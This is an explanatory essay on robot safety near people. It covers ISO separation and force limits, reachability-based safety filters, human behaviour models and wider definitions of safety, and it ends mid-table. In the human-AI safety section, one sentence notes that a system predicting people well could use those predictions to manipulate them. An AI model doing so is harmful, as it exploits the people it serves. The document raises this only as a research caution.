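# Safety beyond collision avoidance for robots that learn from and coordinate with people

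## Robots near people and how collisions are prevented

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with robots working near or with people. Safety there has mostly meant preventing collisions. The robot must not touch anyone or, where touching is part of the job, must not press or strike hard enough to hurt. Some researchers find this too narrow. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) already counted adverse psychological effects among the possible harms. Collision avoidance is still the place to start, because wider notions of safety reuse its vocabulary and much of its mathematics.

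*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), a Berkeley dissertation on robots that learn from and about people, covers robot arms that carry household objects beside a user, four-rotor drones that cross a room where people are walking, ground robots that drive around indoors, and driverless cars that merge into traffic. A factory arm can usually make itself harmless by stopping, but a drone in the air or a car halfway through a merge cannot. In all these settings, the robot has to commit to a motion while the person's next action is still uncertain, and people do unexpected things. Bajcsy's examples include a pedestrian playing soccer at the side of the road and someone who deliberately blocks oncoming cars.

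### Distance and force limits in factories

Factories have detailed rules for preventing collisions between robots and people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and in 2016 it added ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for workplaces that people and robots share. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists the specification's four modes of operation. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly. In the other two, speed-and-separation monitoring and power-and-force limiting, the robot can keep moving on its own while someone is close by.

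Speed and separation monitoring relies on sensors that track how far away the nearest person is. When the distance falls below a minimum, the robot slows down or stops. The minimum has to be long enough for the robot to come to rest before the person can reach it, and ISO/TS 15066 builds it up as a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance the person may cover before the robot has stopped. S_r is the distance the robot covers while the system is still reacting, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand or an arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Bricher and Müller explain that when no sensor measures the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second at separations above half a metre and 2.0 metres per second below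 that.

A simplified version of the sum in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second, the sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 metres during the reaction. Its average speed during steady braking is half its original speed, so it covers another 0.15 metres. The person, walking at the assumed 1.6 metres per second for the full 0.4 seconds, covers 0.64 metres. Adding 0.20 metres for reach and 0.05 metres for sensor error gives a minimum separation of 1.14 metres. This leaves out the robot's own position error, which is typically a tenth of a millimetre.

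The robot's own motion accounts for only 0.25 metres of this distance. More than half of the distance allows for a person walking straight at the machine, and the robot must keep that allowance even for somebody standing still with their back turned, unless it can measure how that person moves. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. Bricher and Müller conclude from the functional safety standards that designers must use the worst response time of the whole sensing chain rather than the typical one.

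Power and force limiting assumes that contact will sometimes happen and aims to keep it painless. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers supplied further reference values. All of these values concerned slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits at twice the slow-contact values or more, on the grounds that tissue tolerates brief loads better.

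A force limit is of little use to a robot until somebody turns it into a speed limit, since speed is what the controller can regulate before contact. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the derivation. It treats the moving arm as a mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, initially at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The arm arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that has disappeared by that moment is ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), and it now sits in the spring. A spring that pushes back with the maximum tolerable force F_max stores an energy of F_max²/(2k). Equating the two energies gives the highest permissible speed:

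v_max = F_max / √(k·μ)

Suppose, for example, that an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a body part of 1 kilogram, with a tissue stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 200 newtons for a brief impact. The spring can store up to 0.4 joules, μ is 0.75 kilograms, and the arm may move at about 1.03 metres per second. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so doubling the limit for brief contacts also doubles the speed. Under a slow-contact limit of 100 newtons, the same arm could move at only 0.52 metres per second. The arm's effective mass also changes with its pose and direction of movement, so a single speed limit for a whole task has to be low enough for the worst pose.

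Manufacturers often run the robot at the lowest admissible speed everywhere. Bricher and Müller combined the two modes on a screwing task with a KUKA arm. Cameras and deep-learning software located individual body parts, and the arm moved fast until someone came within the minimum distance, then slowed to a speed at which contact with the nearest body part would stay within the limits. Because they wanted to avoid stopping the robot, they left the braking term S_s out of the sum. Cycle time fell by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the system as a feasibility study with few subjects, not as a certified safety device, and the time saved depends on the software identifying body parts correctly.

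ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025 and included most of ISO/TS 15066 in the new edition. The introduction to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 1, drops the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation" because only an application can be collaborative. The tool, the workpiece and the task matter as much as the arm, so even a light, rounded arm is unsafe to work beside if it is holding a knife. Zanella and colleagues connect the change to a common belief that collaborative robots are safe by design, which leads to inadequate precautions. The contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of Part 2, and Zanella and colleagues treat the old and new documents as technically equivalent on this point. Van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025) reports that the United States has adopted the revision as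 R15.06-2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes a plan to turn ISO/TS 15066 into a standard of its own.

These rules cover only a small part of the field: workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people present are working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 2, explicitly excludes service robots, consumer products, healthcare and anything airborne. It therefore doesn't cover a delivery drone or an arm that helps someone in their kitchen.

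### States that are doomed before contact

The separation formula is a hand-designed answer to a more general question: from which situations can the robot still avoid an accident? Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, gives an answer for any machine whose motion a designer can model. The method underlies most of Bajcsy's dissertation, and *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a compact version of it.

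The state s is the smallest set of numbers that captures what matters about the situation at one moment. For a robot driving along a straight line towards a person, the distance between them and the robot's speed are enough. A model of the motion, f(s, a), gives the next state when the robot takes action a in state s. The designer decides which states are unacceptable, and these make up the failure set. To let a computer work with this set, the designer supplies a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative inside the set and positive outside it. For collisions, the margin is usually a distance.

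The unsafe set is larger. It contains all the states from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set, whatever it does. A small calculation shows the difference. A robot moves at 2 metres per second towards a person who is standing still, and it can brake by at most 2 metres per second every second. The failure set is any distance below 0.20 metres, so the margin is the distance minus 0.20. Suppose the robot brakes as hard as it can from 1.10 metres away:

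| Time | Distance | Speed | Margin ℓ | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.10 m | 2 m/s | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 s | 0.35 m | 1 m/s | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 s | 0.10 m | 0 m/s | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Failure is already unavoidable in the first row of the table. The robot needs a full metre to stop, and even with perfect braking it will end up 0.10 metres from the person. A distance sensor would report nothing wrong at this point, because the robot is still nearly a metre clear of the failure set.

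The last column holds the quantity that detects this, the safety value V. It satisfies the equation

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The term on the right is the highest value among the next states that the robot can reach from state s. V is the smaller of that value and the present margin. In the bottom row of the table, the margin is −0.10, and nothing the stopped robot does afterwards can undo that. In the middle row, the present margin is 0.15, but the best reachable value is −0.10, so V is −0.10. The same happens in the top row. V is therefore the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as well as it can from now on. A state is unsafe if its V is below 0.

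If the robot had started to brake at 1.40 metres, it would have stopped at 0.40 metres, and V would have been 0.20 throughout. The boundary between safe and unsafe distances depends on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The boundary is 1.20 metres at the speed in this example and 4.20 metres at 4 metres per second.

The equation defines V in terms of itself, so a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts with V equal to the margin everywhere, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the values settle. On a grid, the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables in the state. With 100 grid values per variable, the braking robot needs 10,000 grid points, and a quadcopter described by three positions and three velocities needs a trillion. Much of the work on larger problems therefore replaces the grid with an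 approximation, often a neural network, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Once V is known, it can supervise a robot that was designed without it. A safety filter is a program that watches the robot's intended actions and replaces those that would lead into the unsafe set. The simplest kind switches. While V is above 0, the robot's ordinary controller does as it likes. When V falls to 0, the filter takes over and picks the action that leads to the highest next value, which in the example means full braking at 1.20 metres and no intervention before that. (A computer that acts in discrete steps has to switch slightly earlier, by checking the value of the state that the next action would produce.)

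This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to verify the ordinary controller. Bajcsy describes a wheeled robot steered by a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a speed and a turn rate. The network usually avoids the furniture but occasionally turns too sharply near a chair leg. The filter corrects the turn at the boundary and otherwise leaves the network's commands unchanged.

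The guarantee holds only under the conditions that the model describes. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at half the expected deceleration, the true boundary in the example moves out to 2.20 metres, and a filter that waits until 1.20 metres acts one metre too late. Obstacles not known in advance cause a similar problem. Bajcsy and colleagues developed one remedy, which treats every part of the room that the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle and updates V locally as the robot sees more. It assumes that the sensors work perfectly within their range.

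### The person as an opponent

Designers can protect a robot against a wet floor or a gust of wind by adding a second player to the calculation, one that always picks the worst disturbance the model permits. The same device works for people. If h stands for the person's action, the equation becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over h of V(f(s, a, h)) }

The robot picks the action that is best for safety, and the person then picks the reply that is worst for safety. The game is zero-sum, so whatever margin one player gains, the other loses. Choosing second favours the person, who knows the robot's current action, but the robot can adjust at the next step. Bajcsy contrasts this with an even more pessimistic game in which the robot must fix its entire plan at the outset.

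The equation assumes the worst-case human model, in which a person may do anything physically possible, including what is most dangerous. In the braking example, if the person can walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 metres per second, they can cover 1.6 metres in the one second the robot needs to stop. The robot still travels one metre in that second, so it has to start braking at 2.80 metres instead of 1.20. This is the ISO separation distance in a different notation.

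After the robot in this example has stopped, the person can keep walking and bump into it. If the failure set includes every contact, and the robot cannot back away fast enough, then no starting distance is safe given enough time. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" when someone runs into it. The 2.80 metres above is the right answer only if the designer counts contact as a failure only while the robot is moving. The person's assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second is also a choice, since people can run, and a worst-case calculation covers only what falls within such chosen limits.

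Within those bounds the guarantee is strong, which is the argument for the model. It seems plainly right for an aircraft in wind, because wind follows no reliable pattern. But people have habits, and a robot that ignores them becomes conservative, giving up speed or task success to guard against unlikely events. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a typical case in which a driverless car tries to merge next to a human driver. The driver yields, but the filter must allow for the driver speeding up and swerving into the gap, so it takes over, steers away and aborts the merge.

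Some planners use a cruder form of the worst-case model, without a game. They mark every place the person could reach by a given time and forbid the robot from being there. At 1.6 metres per second, that region is a disc with a radius of 4.8 metres after three seconds, or about 72 square metres, which is larger than most rooms. In one comparison in Bajcsy's dissertation, a robot that planned this way had to leave the environment to stay clear of a single pedestrian. The game is less restrictive because it takes the robot's later evasive moves into account, but it still models the pedestrian as trying to cause a collision.

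Conservatism makes a robot less useful. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot could meet the safety limits trivially by staying switched off. But Bajcsy concedes that any relaxation of the worst-case assumption weakens the guarantee in the unlikely event that the person behaves like an adversary. The remaining problem is to decide how much to relax the assumption, and on what evidence.

### Predicting what a person will probably do

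To relax the assumption, the robot needs a human model, which is a description of how people behave that it can use to predict what a person will do next. The worst-case model is one example. Bajcsy sorts the others by what they assume. Some assume that the person's current motion will continue, for instance that a pedestrian will keep walking at the same velocity. This works for a second or so, but it ignores where the person is trying to go. Others learn patterns from recorded behaviour. Driverless car companies favour these models, although they need a lot of data and can fail in situations unlike the recordings. Still others assume that the person is pursuing a goal and predict actions that serve it.

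The most common member of this last family in Bajcsy's work, and in much of the research that builds on it, is the noisily rational model. In this model people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal. The idea came to robotics from econometrics and mathematical psychology. Its formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action measures how well it serves the goal, counting both the immediate step and the best the person could do afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each action by the total over all possible actions gives probabilities that add up to one. The confidence parameter β sets how closely the robot expects the person's actions to follow the goal.

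For a pedestrian, Bajcsy takes the value of a step to be minus the length of the step, minus the distance that then remains to the goal. Suppose a woman stands 5 metres from a door and can take a one-metre step forward, left, right or back. The forward step has a value of −1 − 4 = −5. A step to either side leaves her 5.10 metres from the door and has a value of −6.10. A step back has a value of −7. The formula then gives these probabilities:

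| Step | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 25% | 56% | 93% |
| Left | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| Right | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| Back | 25% | 8% | 0.2% |

When β is 0, the door has no effect on the prediction, and all steps are equally likely. As β grows, the prediction concentrates on the direct route, and in the limit the model describes someone who always takes the best step.

The choice of β determines how cautious the robot will be. Bajcsy's planner ignores places where the probability of finding the person is below a threshold that the designer sets. If the threshold is 1 per cent, then at β = 3 the robot may pass right behind the woman, because the modelled chance of a step back is 0.2 per cent. At β = 1 the chance is nearly 8 per cent and the robot has to keep clear. In either case, the planner offers only a low probability of collision according to the model, which is a weaker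 guarantee than the game provides.

So far we have assumed that the robot has been told which door she wants. Usually it has to infer this from her movements by Bayesian updating. The robot assigns a probability to each hypothesis about where she is going. When it observes a movement, it multiplies each probability by how likely that movement would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the hypotheses that better predicted the movement.

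Suppose there is a second door, 5 metres to the woman's left, and the robot initially gives each door a probability of 50 per cent. She steps forward. With β at 1, that step had a probability of 56 per cent if she wanted the door ahead, and 18 per cent if she wanted the door on the left, since it would then be a step to the side. The robot multiplies each door's probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, which raises its belief in the door ahead to 75 per cent. A second step forward raises it to about 92 per cent. A robot that expects people to be more purposeful draws stronger conclusions from the same evidence. With β at 3, the first step alone would have raised its belief to 96 per cent.

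Updating only redistributes probability among the robot's existing hypotheses. If the woman is walking to a coffee machine that isn't one of them, the robot still divides 100 per cent of the probability between the two doors, and a few steps roughly toward one door will make it nearly certain that she is going there. Roboticists call this misspecification, meaning that none of the robot's hypotheses is correct. More observations do not fix it, although a robot that also treats β as unknown and estimates it as the person moves has some chance of detecting the problem.

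## What else can count as a safety failure

If a robot misjudges which door a woman wants and bumps into her, everybody will call it a safety failure. People disagree about whether it is also a safety failure when the robot never touches her but blocks her way, frightens her, or picks up a habit she never meant to teach it. In the last chapter of her 2022 dissertation, Bajcsy argued that robotics needs notions of safety that cover such cases too.

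She says that research on robot safety around people, including most of her own dissertation, had concentrated on avoiding collisions. She saw the limits of this focus when a robot misread her corrections during a household task, learned to carry her coffee mugs at an angle, and spilled the coffee. Besides collisions, she lists poor coordination, discomfort, mistaken learning and unintended long-term consequences as things that can go wrong.

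Bajcsy proposes to extend the meaning of safety to include safe learning from people and safe coordination with them. To learn safely, a robot should be able to work out which human inputs to learn from, which to ignore because someone is trying to mislead it, and how to get more information from the people around it. Safe coordination matters even when the robot isn't learning. A robot could fail at it by being a bad influence on people nearby, or by "selfish" behaviour, such as a car getting ahead at other drivers' expense. She wants to study coordination with game theory because it describes how each party's choices affect the other's.

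She is also concerned about the limits of models of people. Recordings of drivers mostly show ordinary behaviour, such as driving straight along a highway, so a neural network trained on them has little data for predicting rare behaviour. A robot that builds its own description of a scene from camera images can have subtler gaps. During a handover, it may register where a person's hand is but miss that the direction of their body also helps predict what they will do. Such errors can also cause collisions, so this part of her programme would be worth pursuing even if safety still meant only avoiding collisions.

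The chapter, a research agenda of about three pages, doesn't specify which situations would belong in the failure set if a bad influence counted as a failure. Without a failure set, the unsafe set can't be computed and a safety filter has nothing to enforce. More exact definitions exist, but they conflict with one another.

### Harmless contact and harm without contact

Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, made the failure set smaller. Their robot helps a person put an arm into a sleeve. The armhole is narrow, so the robot has to stay right beside the arm, and a planner that forbids all contact may simply freeze. They therefore call the person safe if the robot avoids a collision or if the collision is harmless. They measure harmlessness by the impact potential:

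Ω = (1 + e) · μ · |v_R − v_H|

Here v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the person, and μ is the same combination of their masses used to calculate speed limits from force limits. The number e is how strongly the two bounce off each other, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. With effective masses of 3 kilograms and 1 kilogram, μ is 0.75 kilograms. If the robot moves at 0.4 metres per second into an arm at rest, with no bounce, Ω is 0.30. If the arm is moving in the same direction at 0.3 metres per second, Ω drops to 0.075. The robot can therefore stay within a limit on Ω either by slowing down or by moving along with the person.

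Li and colleagues took the idea from Lasota and colleagues, who want robots to avoid contact whenever they can and to make it harmless when it is unavoidable or the task requires it. Li's group dropped that order of preference, which gives the planner more freedom. In a simulation and in real dressing trials, their planner worked more efficiently without becoming less safe. Its safety guarantee holds with high probability for the whole run, which is stronger than the same probability at every step. If each step independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of completing a thousand steps safely would be only about 37 per cent. The guarantee assumes that people never hurt themselves on a robot that has stopped.

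This definition covers only physical harm. Lasota and colleagues also count psychological harm, and they treat psychological factors as a way of ensuring safety, alongside control, motion planning and prediction. By their standard, a dressing robot that never presses too hard but frightens its user every morning has a safety problem. To address it, an engineer needs a way to measure the user's fear.

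### Measuring how safe people feel

Researchers call a person's own sense of being safe perceived safety. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to capture it in a formula that uses the same quantities as ordinary collision avoidance. For a robot that is approaching someone, the formula is

index = [(d − v²/(2A) − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

where d is the distance in metres, v is the speed at which the two are closing in, and A is the robot's strongest braking, so that v²/(2A) is its stopping distance. The figures 0.46 and 3.7 come from research on personal space. They mark the outer edge of intimate distance and the point where public distance begins. The formula cuts off results below 0 or above 1, and a higher index means more safety. The exponent ρ adapts it to the individual.

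Suppose a robot is 2 metres away, approaching at 0.75 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². The part in brackets is then 0.39, which is also the index for someone with a ρ of 1. The index is 0.76 for a more tolerant person with a ρ of 0.29, and 0.15 for a nervous person with a ρ of 2.

Pandey and colleagues staged a medical evacuation to find out what values of ρ people have. The 61 participants had an average age of 20. Of these, 31 played casualties who waited for a wheeled robot to fetch them and carry them away on a platform, and the other 30 stood by the 11-metre route as bystanders. Each person took part in six runs, two in each of three modes: slow autonomous driving at 0.3 metres per second, fast autonomous driving at 0.75, and remote control at 0.5. Participants did not know that the robot was remote-controlled in the third mode. After each run they rated how safe, calm and comfortable they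 had felt. The researchers calculated the ρ that best matched each person's ratings only after the runs, so the robot never adjusted its behaviour to anyone.

Bystanders felt safer than casualties, with average ratings of 5.46 and 4.23 out of 7. Casualties who said they were relaxed tended to have a higher index (a correlation of 0.69), as did participants in both roles who found the robot predictable.

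The fitted exponents are harder to interpret. Casualties had an average ρ of 0.29, against 0.97 for bystanders. Pandey and colleagues interpret this as greater tolerance of closeness and suggest that casualties felt safer, although casualties gave the lower ratings. Their ρ was probably low because the robot had to drive right up to them. Distance alone would then give an index near 0, and only a small exponent can raise it to match a middling rating. A low ρ would mean that someone felt safer than the distance suggests, but they could still have felt unsafe.

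The effect of repetition is also unclear. From the first run to the second in each mode, the casualties' index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But the casualties' ratings of the stages of a run rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The index draws on only one of those stages, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an index that can fall while people report feeling safer is a poor basis for a rule that a robot must never break.

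### Critical needs as the boundary

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. They intend the definition to cover both robots and chatbots. A critical need is one whose violation does unacceptable and often irreparable damage. Their examples of failure are physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm.

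They distinguish needs from values, which are things a person would like more or less of. Mathematically, values belong in the objective, where a robot can trade one against another, for example by working a little more slowly to keep a kitchen tidier. Needs are constraints, and no gain in speed or tidiness can make up for violating one.

To express such failures, Bajcsy and Fisac need a richer description of the situation than distance and speed. Their state has three parts:

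z = [s, z_AI, z_H]

The first part, s, is the state of the world. The second, z_AI, is the internal state of the robot or other AI system, which holds its current understanding of the interaction. The third, z_H, is the person's internal state, including beliefs and intentions. The actions of the robot and the person change all three parts, which affects what each does next.

Suppose a robot hands someone a mug of hot tea. The person touches the mug lightly, expecting the robot to hold on until they say they are ready. The robot mistakes the touch for a firm grip and lets go. The distances and speeds would look ordinary until the mug fell. The two mistaken beliefs had already created the danger, so a safety calculation can anticipate it only if its state includes those beliefs.

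The robot cannot observe the person's internal state directly. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define the failure set twice. The true one contains the combinations of world and person in which a critical need is violated. The inferred one contains the robot's own internal states in which, as far as it can tell, a violation may have occurred. The robot can only try to stay out of the inferred set, which it does by solving the familiar game on its own internal state:

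V(z_AI) = min{ ℓ(z_AI), max over a of min over h of E[V(next z_AI)] }

As before, ℓ is the margin to the failure set, a is the robot's action and h is the person's. The person may choose any action that the robot's human model allows. Designers can make this range as wide as in the worst-case human model, or narrow it by assuming, for instance, that people don't knowingly harm themselves. E is an average over what the robot may observe next, and averaging weakens the guarantee. If the robot is equally likely to end up with a value of 1 or −0.5, the average is 0.25, so the state can count as safe even though failure is as likely as not.

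The paper gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, the child may use a metal one. A safety filter would change the message to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Like the braking robot, the filter has to act well before anything looks wrong.

Somebody still has to specify the failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers write some needs as explicit rules and that users state others, such as a severe allergy. A system might infer more from a user's behaviour over time. For common-sense needs, they propose querying a large AI model, and they show GPT-4 identifying a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. They call this evidence anecdotal, and their paper is a roadmap that doesn't include a working filter. They also expect that systems with learned components will have only statistical assurances for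 the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would remain possible. A system that predicts people well enough to protect them could also use those predictions to manipulate them.

### Indirect injuries and harms without injury

The metal bowl and the hot tea both lead to ordinary physical injury, but in a way that a distance sensor would miss. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, imagine a longer chain of events at an airport. A humanoid robot with luggage follows its user's powered wheelchair through the crowd. It gently touches the shoulder of a woman in the way. She turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. The robot throws its arms forward to steady itself and hits a passer-by. Its arm gives way on contact, so the passer-by is unhurt, but the recoil sends the robot toppling towards the wheelchair. The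 wheelchair jerks forward to protect its user and rolls over an elderly person's foot.

Every move by the two machines follows a sensible rule, yet the result is a serious injury. This is a failure under the existing definition of safety, because the failure set already includes injury. The robot needs a better model of how its actions lead to injury, including how people react to being touched. The same is true when a robot's signals are unclear and someone puts a hand in the wrong place.

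Other harms on these lists involve no injury. People can be frightened by a large machine, lose their savings to bad advice, or have to clean up spilled cold coffee. Salvini and colleagues discuss fear and distress alongside the physical hazards of robots in crowds. Better prediction alone cannot settle whether such outcomes are safety failures, because someone has to decide which are bad enough to count. The line between these harms and injury is not always sharp, since prolonged stress can damage a person's health.

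### Objections to a wider definition

If safety includes fear, inconvenience and bad influence, it becomes hard to distinguish from comfort, performance or ethics. Some researchers avoid this by using the word only for physical risk. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) follow the usual terminology of machine safety, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health. They treat two other qualities separately: whether people can anticipate what the robot will do and recognise its goal, and whether people form an accurate idea of its abilities and role. They consider a robot trustworthy only if there is evidence of safety and both of these qualities.

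Physical and psychological safety should be assessed separately because a robot can do well on one and badly on the other. It may limit contact forces but be hard to anticipate, or be predictable but hit hard, and an overall score could hide either fault. Physical risk is also easier to check, because contact force can be compared with a permitted limit and nobody has a comparable limit for distress. Pagliarani and colleagues define a force margin as 1 minus the ratio of the actual force to the permitted force, so a contact of 150 newtons under a limit of 200 has a margin of 0.25.

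Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, make a similar separation in designing a robot arm. The arm plans its motion to stop before any predicted collision. Within that constraint, they vary its top speed and the distance it keeps to produce four styles of motion. Untrained participants rated these styles differently on scales such as "aggressive" to "gentle". Lopez and colleagues call this quality acceptability, and they want designers to pursue it together with safety. They largely agree with advocates of a wider definition about what a good robot should do, but disagree about which of those requirements should be absolute.

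Learning also makes a robot harder to certify. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) examined ISO's draft rules for shared workplaces. The rules require assessors to have the final hardware, software, workplace and task before anyone uses the robot, and they assume that experts can foresee every hazardous condition. Neither condition holds for a robot that learns new tasks from its co-workers. A safe demonstration also does not guarantee that the robot's version will be safe. In one experiment the paper cites, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but moved its hand quite differently because its grip and hand structure differed from the person's.

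They propose doing part of the assessment while the robot is working. A monitor continually compares the robot's behaviour with fixed safety requirements and prevents violations. It has to check only what the robot is doing, not everything it might have learned to do. But somebody must first write the requirements in a form that a program can check, which is possible for a force limit but not yet for "do not influence people badly". Certifying a robot that keeps learning is a problem even under the narrowest definition of safety, and widening the definition adds requirements that nobody yet knows how to test.

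Bajcsy and Fisac's distinction between needs and values answers part of the objection. It moves comfort, most of performance, and some of what Bajcsy called safety in 2022 out of safety and into the objective. Spilling boiling coffee on a child violates a need, whereas spilling cold coffee on a table violates only a preference. Similarly, making other cars wait a few seconds is inconsiderate, but forcing them to brake hard may injure someone.

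The distinction works less well for psychological harm. The definition gives no threshold for how much distress violates a critical need, so the designer has to choose one. Some people may also become distressed whatever a robot does. If the human model includes that reaction and the failure set includes distress, a worst-case calculation classifies every state as unsafe, just as no starting distance is safe when a person can walk into a stationary robot. The designer can exclude such reactions from the human model, but the guarantee then depends on predicting emotions correctly. Pandey and colleagues' results suggest that this is still difficult even for a robot on a fixed route. For now, the needs-based definition is most useful for indirect injuries, where people already agree on what counts as failure.

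### Stress and self-changing machines in European law

Some legislation covers more than physical contact. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, but it also requires manufacturers to eliminate operators' discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress or reduce them to the minimum possible. Manufacturers should avoid letting the machine set the pace of work or requiring people to concentrate for long periods while monitoring it. A machine that changes its own behaviour and works with some autonomy should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do and why. A separate clause on moving parts requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress in ways that suit whether people only share a space with the machine or interact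 with it.

These duties have no numerical limits like those for contact force. "The minimum possible" is a goal, much like a value in Bajcsy and Fisac's sense. The general duty to reduce stress also protects only operators, including people who install, clean or repair the machine but not people who walk past.

The regulation is stricter about machines that change themselves. Before putting such a machine on the market, manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of its behaviour. They must also prevent changes to its settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes it makes during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components that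 change their behaviour through machine learning among the products that an outside body must assess. These rules restrict what a robot may learn when the result could hurt someone, but they do not stop it from learning a habit that is merely irritating.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. A document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the date and notes that the regulation will apply there too. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes a recent change to how the regulation fits with the EU's AI Act. Until July 2026, it looked as though a machine with an AI safety function would have to meet two overlapping sets of technical rules. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, now makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for such machines. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's requirements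 for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union regulation excludes aircraft, most road vehicles and many household appliances. Its provisions on stress and learning therefore do not cover most of the drones and cars in Bajcsy's examples, and may not cover some home robots.

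## Noticing that a prediction of human behaviour is wrong

Bajcsy shows how a robot with a sensible human model can still fly into somebody, using the example of a small drone crossing a room while a woman walks towards a door. The drone's model accounts for which door she wants, but not for a puddle of coffee in her way, which its sensors cannot detect. The model therefore fails to predict that she will turn aside just before the puddle and walk round it.

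The drone predicts the woman's steps with the noisily rational model, and the designer has fixed the confidence parameter β at 10. When she is 5 metres from the door, the model gives a one-metre step to the left a probability of about 1 in 60,000. This is far below the planner's threshold of 1 per cent, so the planner treats the floor beside her path as empty. The planner also favours short routes, and a short route may well cross that strip of floor. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a planner, being an optimiser, will exploit errors in its model wherever the model gives no warning of them.

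The drone's prediction is still wrong after she first steps aside. The drone updates her position to a metre further left, but with β still at 10 it predicts that she will walk straight to the door from there, and it makes the same mistake at the next step. In one of Bajcsy's examples, with β fixed at 20, the drone hits the pedestrian.

The designer could fix β at 0.05 instead. Steps in all four directions then have nearly equal probabilities, between 24 and 26 per cent, and the drone makes a wide detour. But it makes the same detour when there is no puddle and she is walking straight to the door.

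### Estimating β from what the person does

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let the robot estimate β while it watches the person. They treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model describes the person at the moment. Other researchers often call β the rationality coefficient, which suggests that a low value means the person is making bad decisions. But the woman has a good reason to walk round the puddle, and the robot predicts her path wrongly because its model doesn't include the puddle.

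The robot keeps a belief over β, which is a probability for each of a few candidate values. Bajcsy uses five values and starts with equal probabilities. After each action it observes, the robot updates the belief using Bayes' rule, as it would to infer a goal.

A case with two actions and two candidate values is small enough to work out by hand. One action is better for the person's goal than the other, and their values differ by 1. β is either 0.1 or 3, with equal probability at the start. The noisily rational model gives these probabilities:

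| Action | If β = 0.1 | If β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
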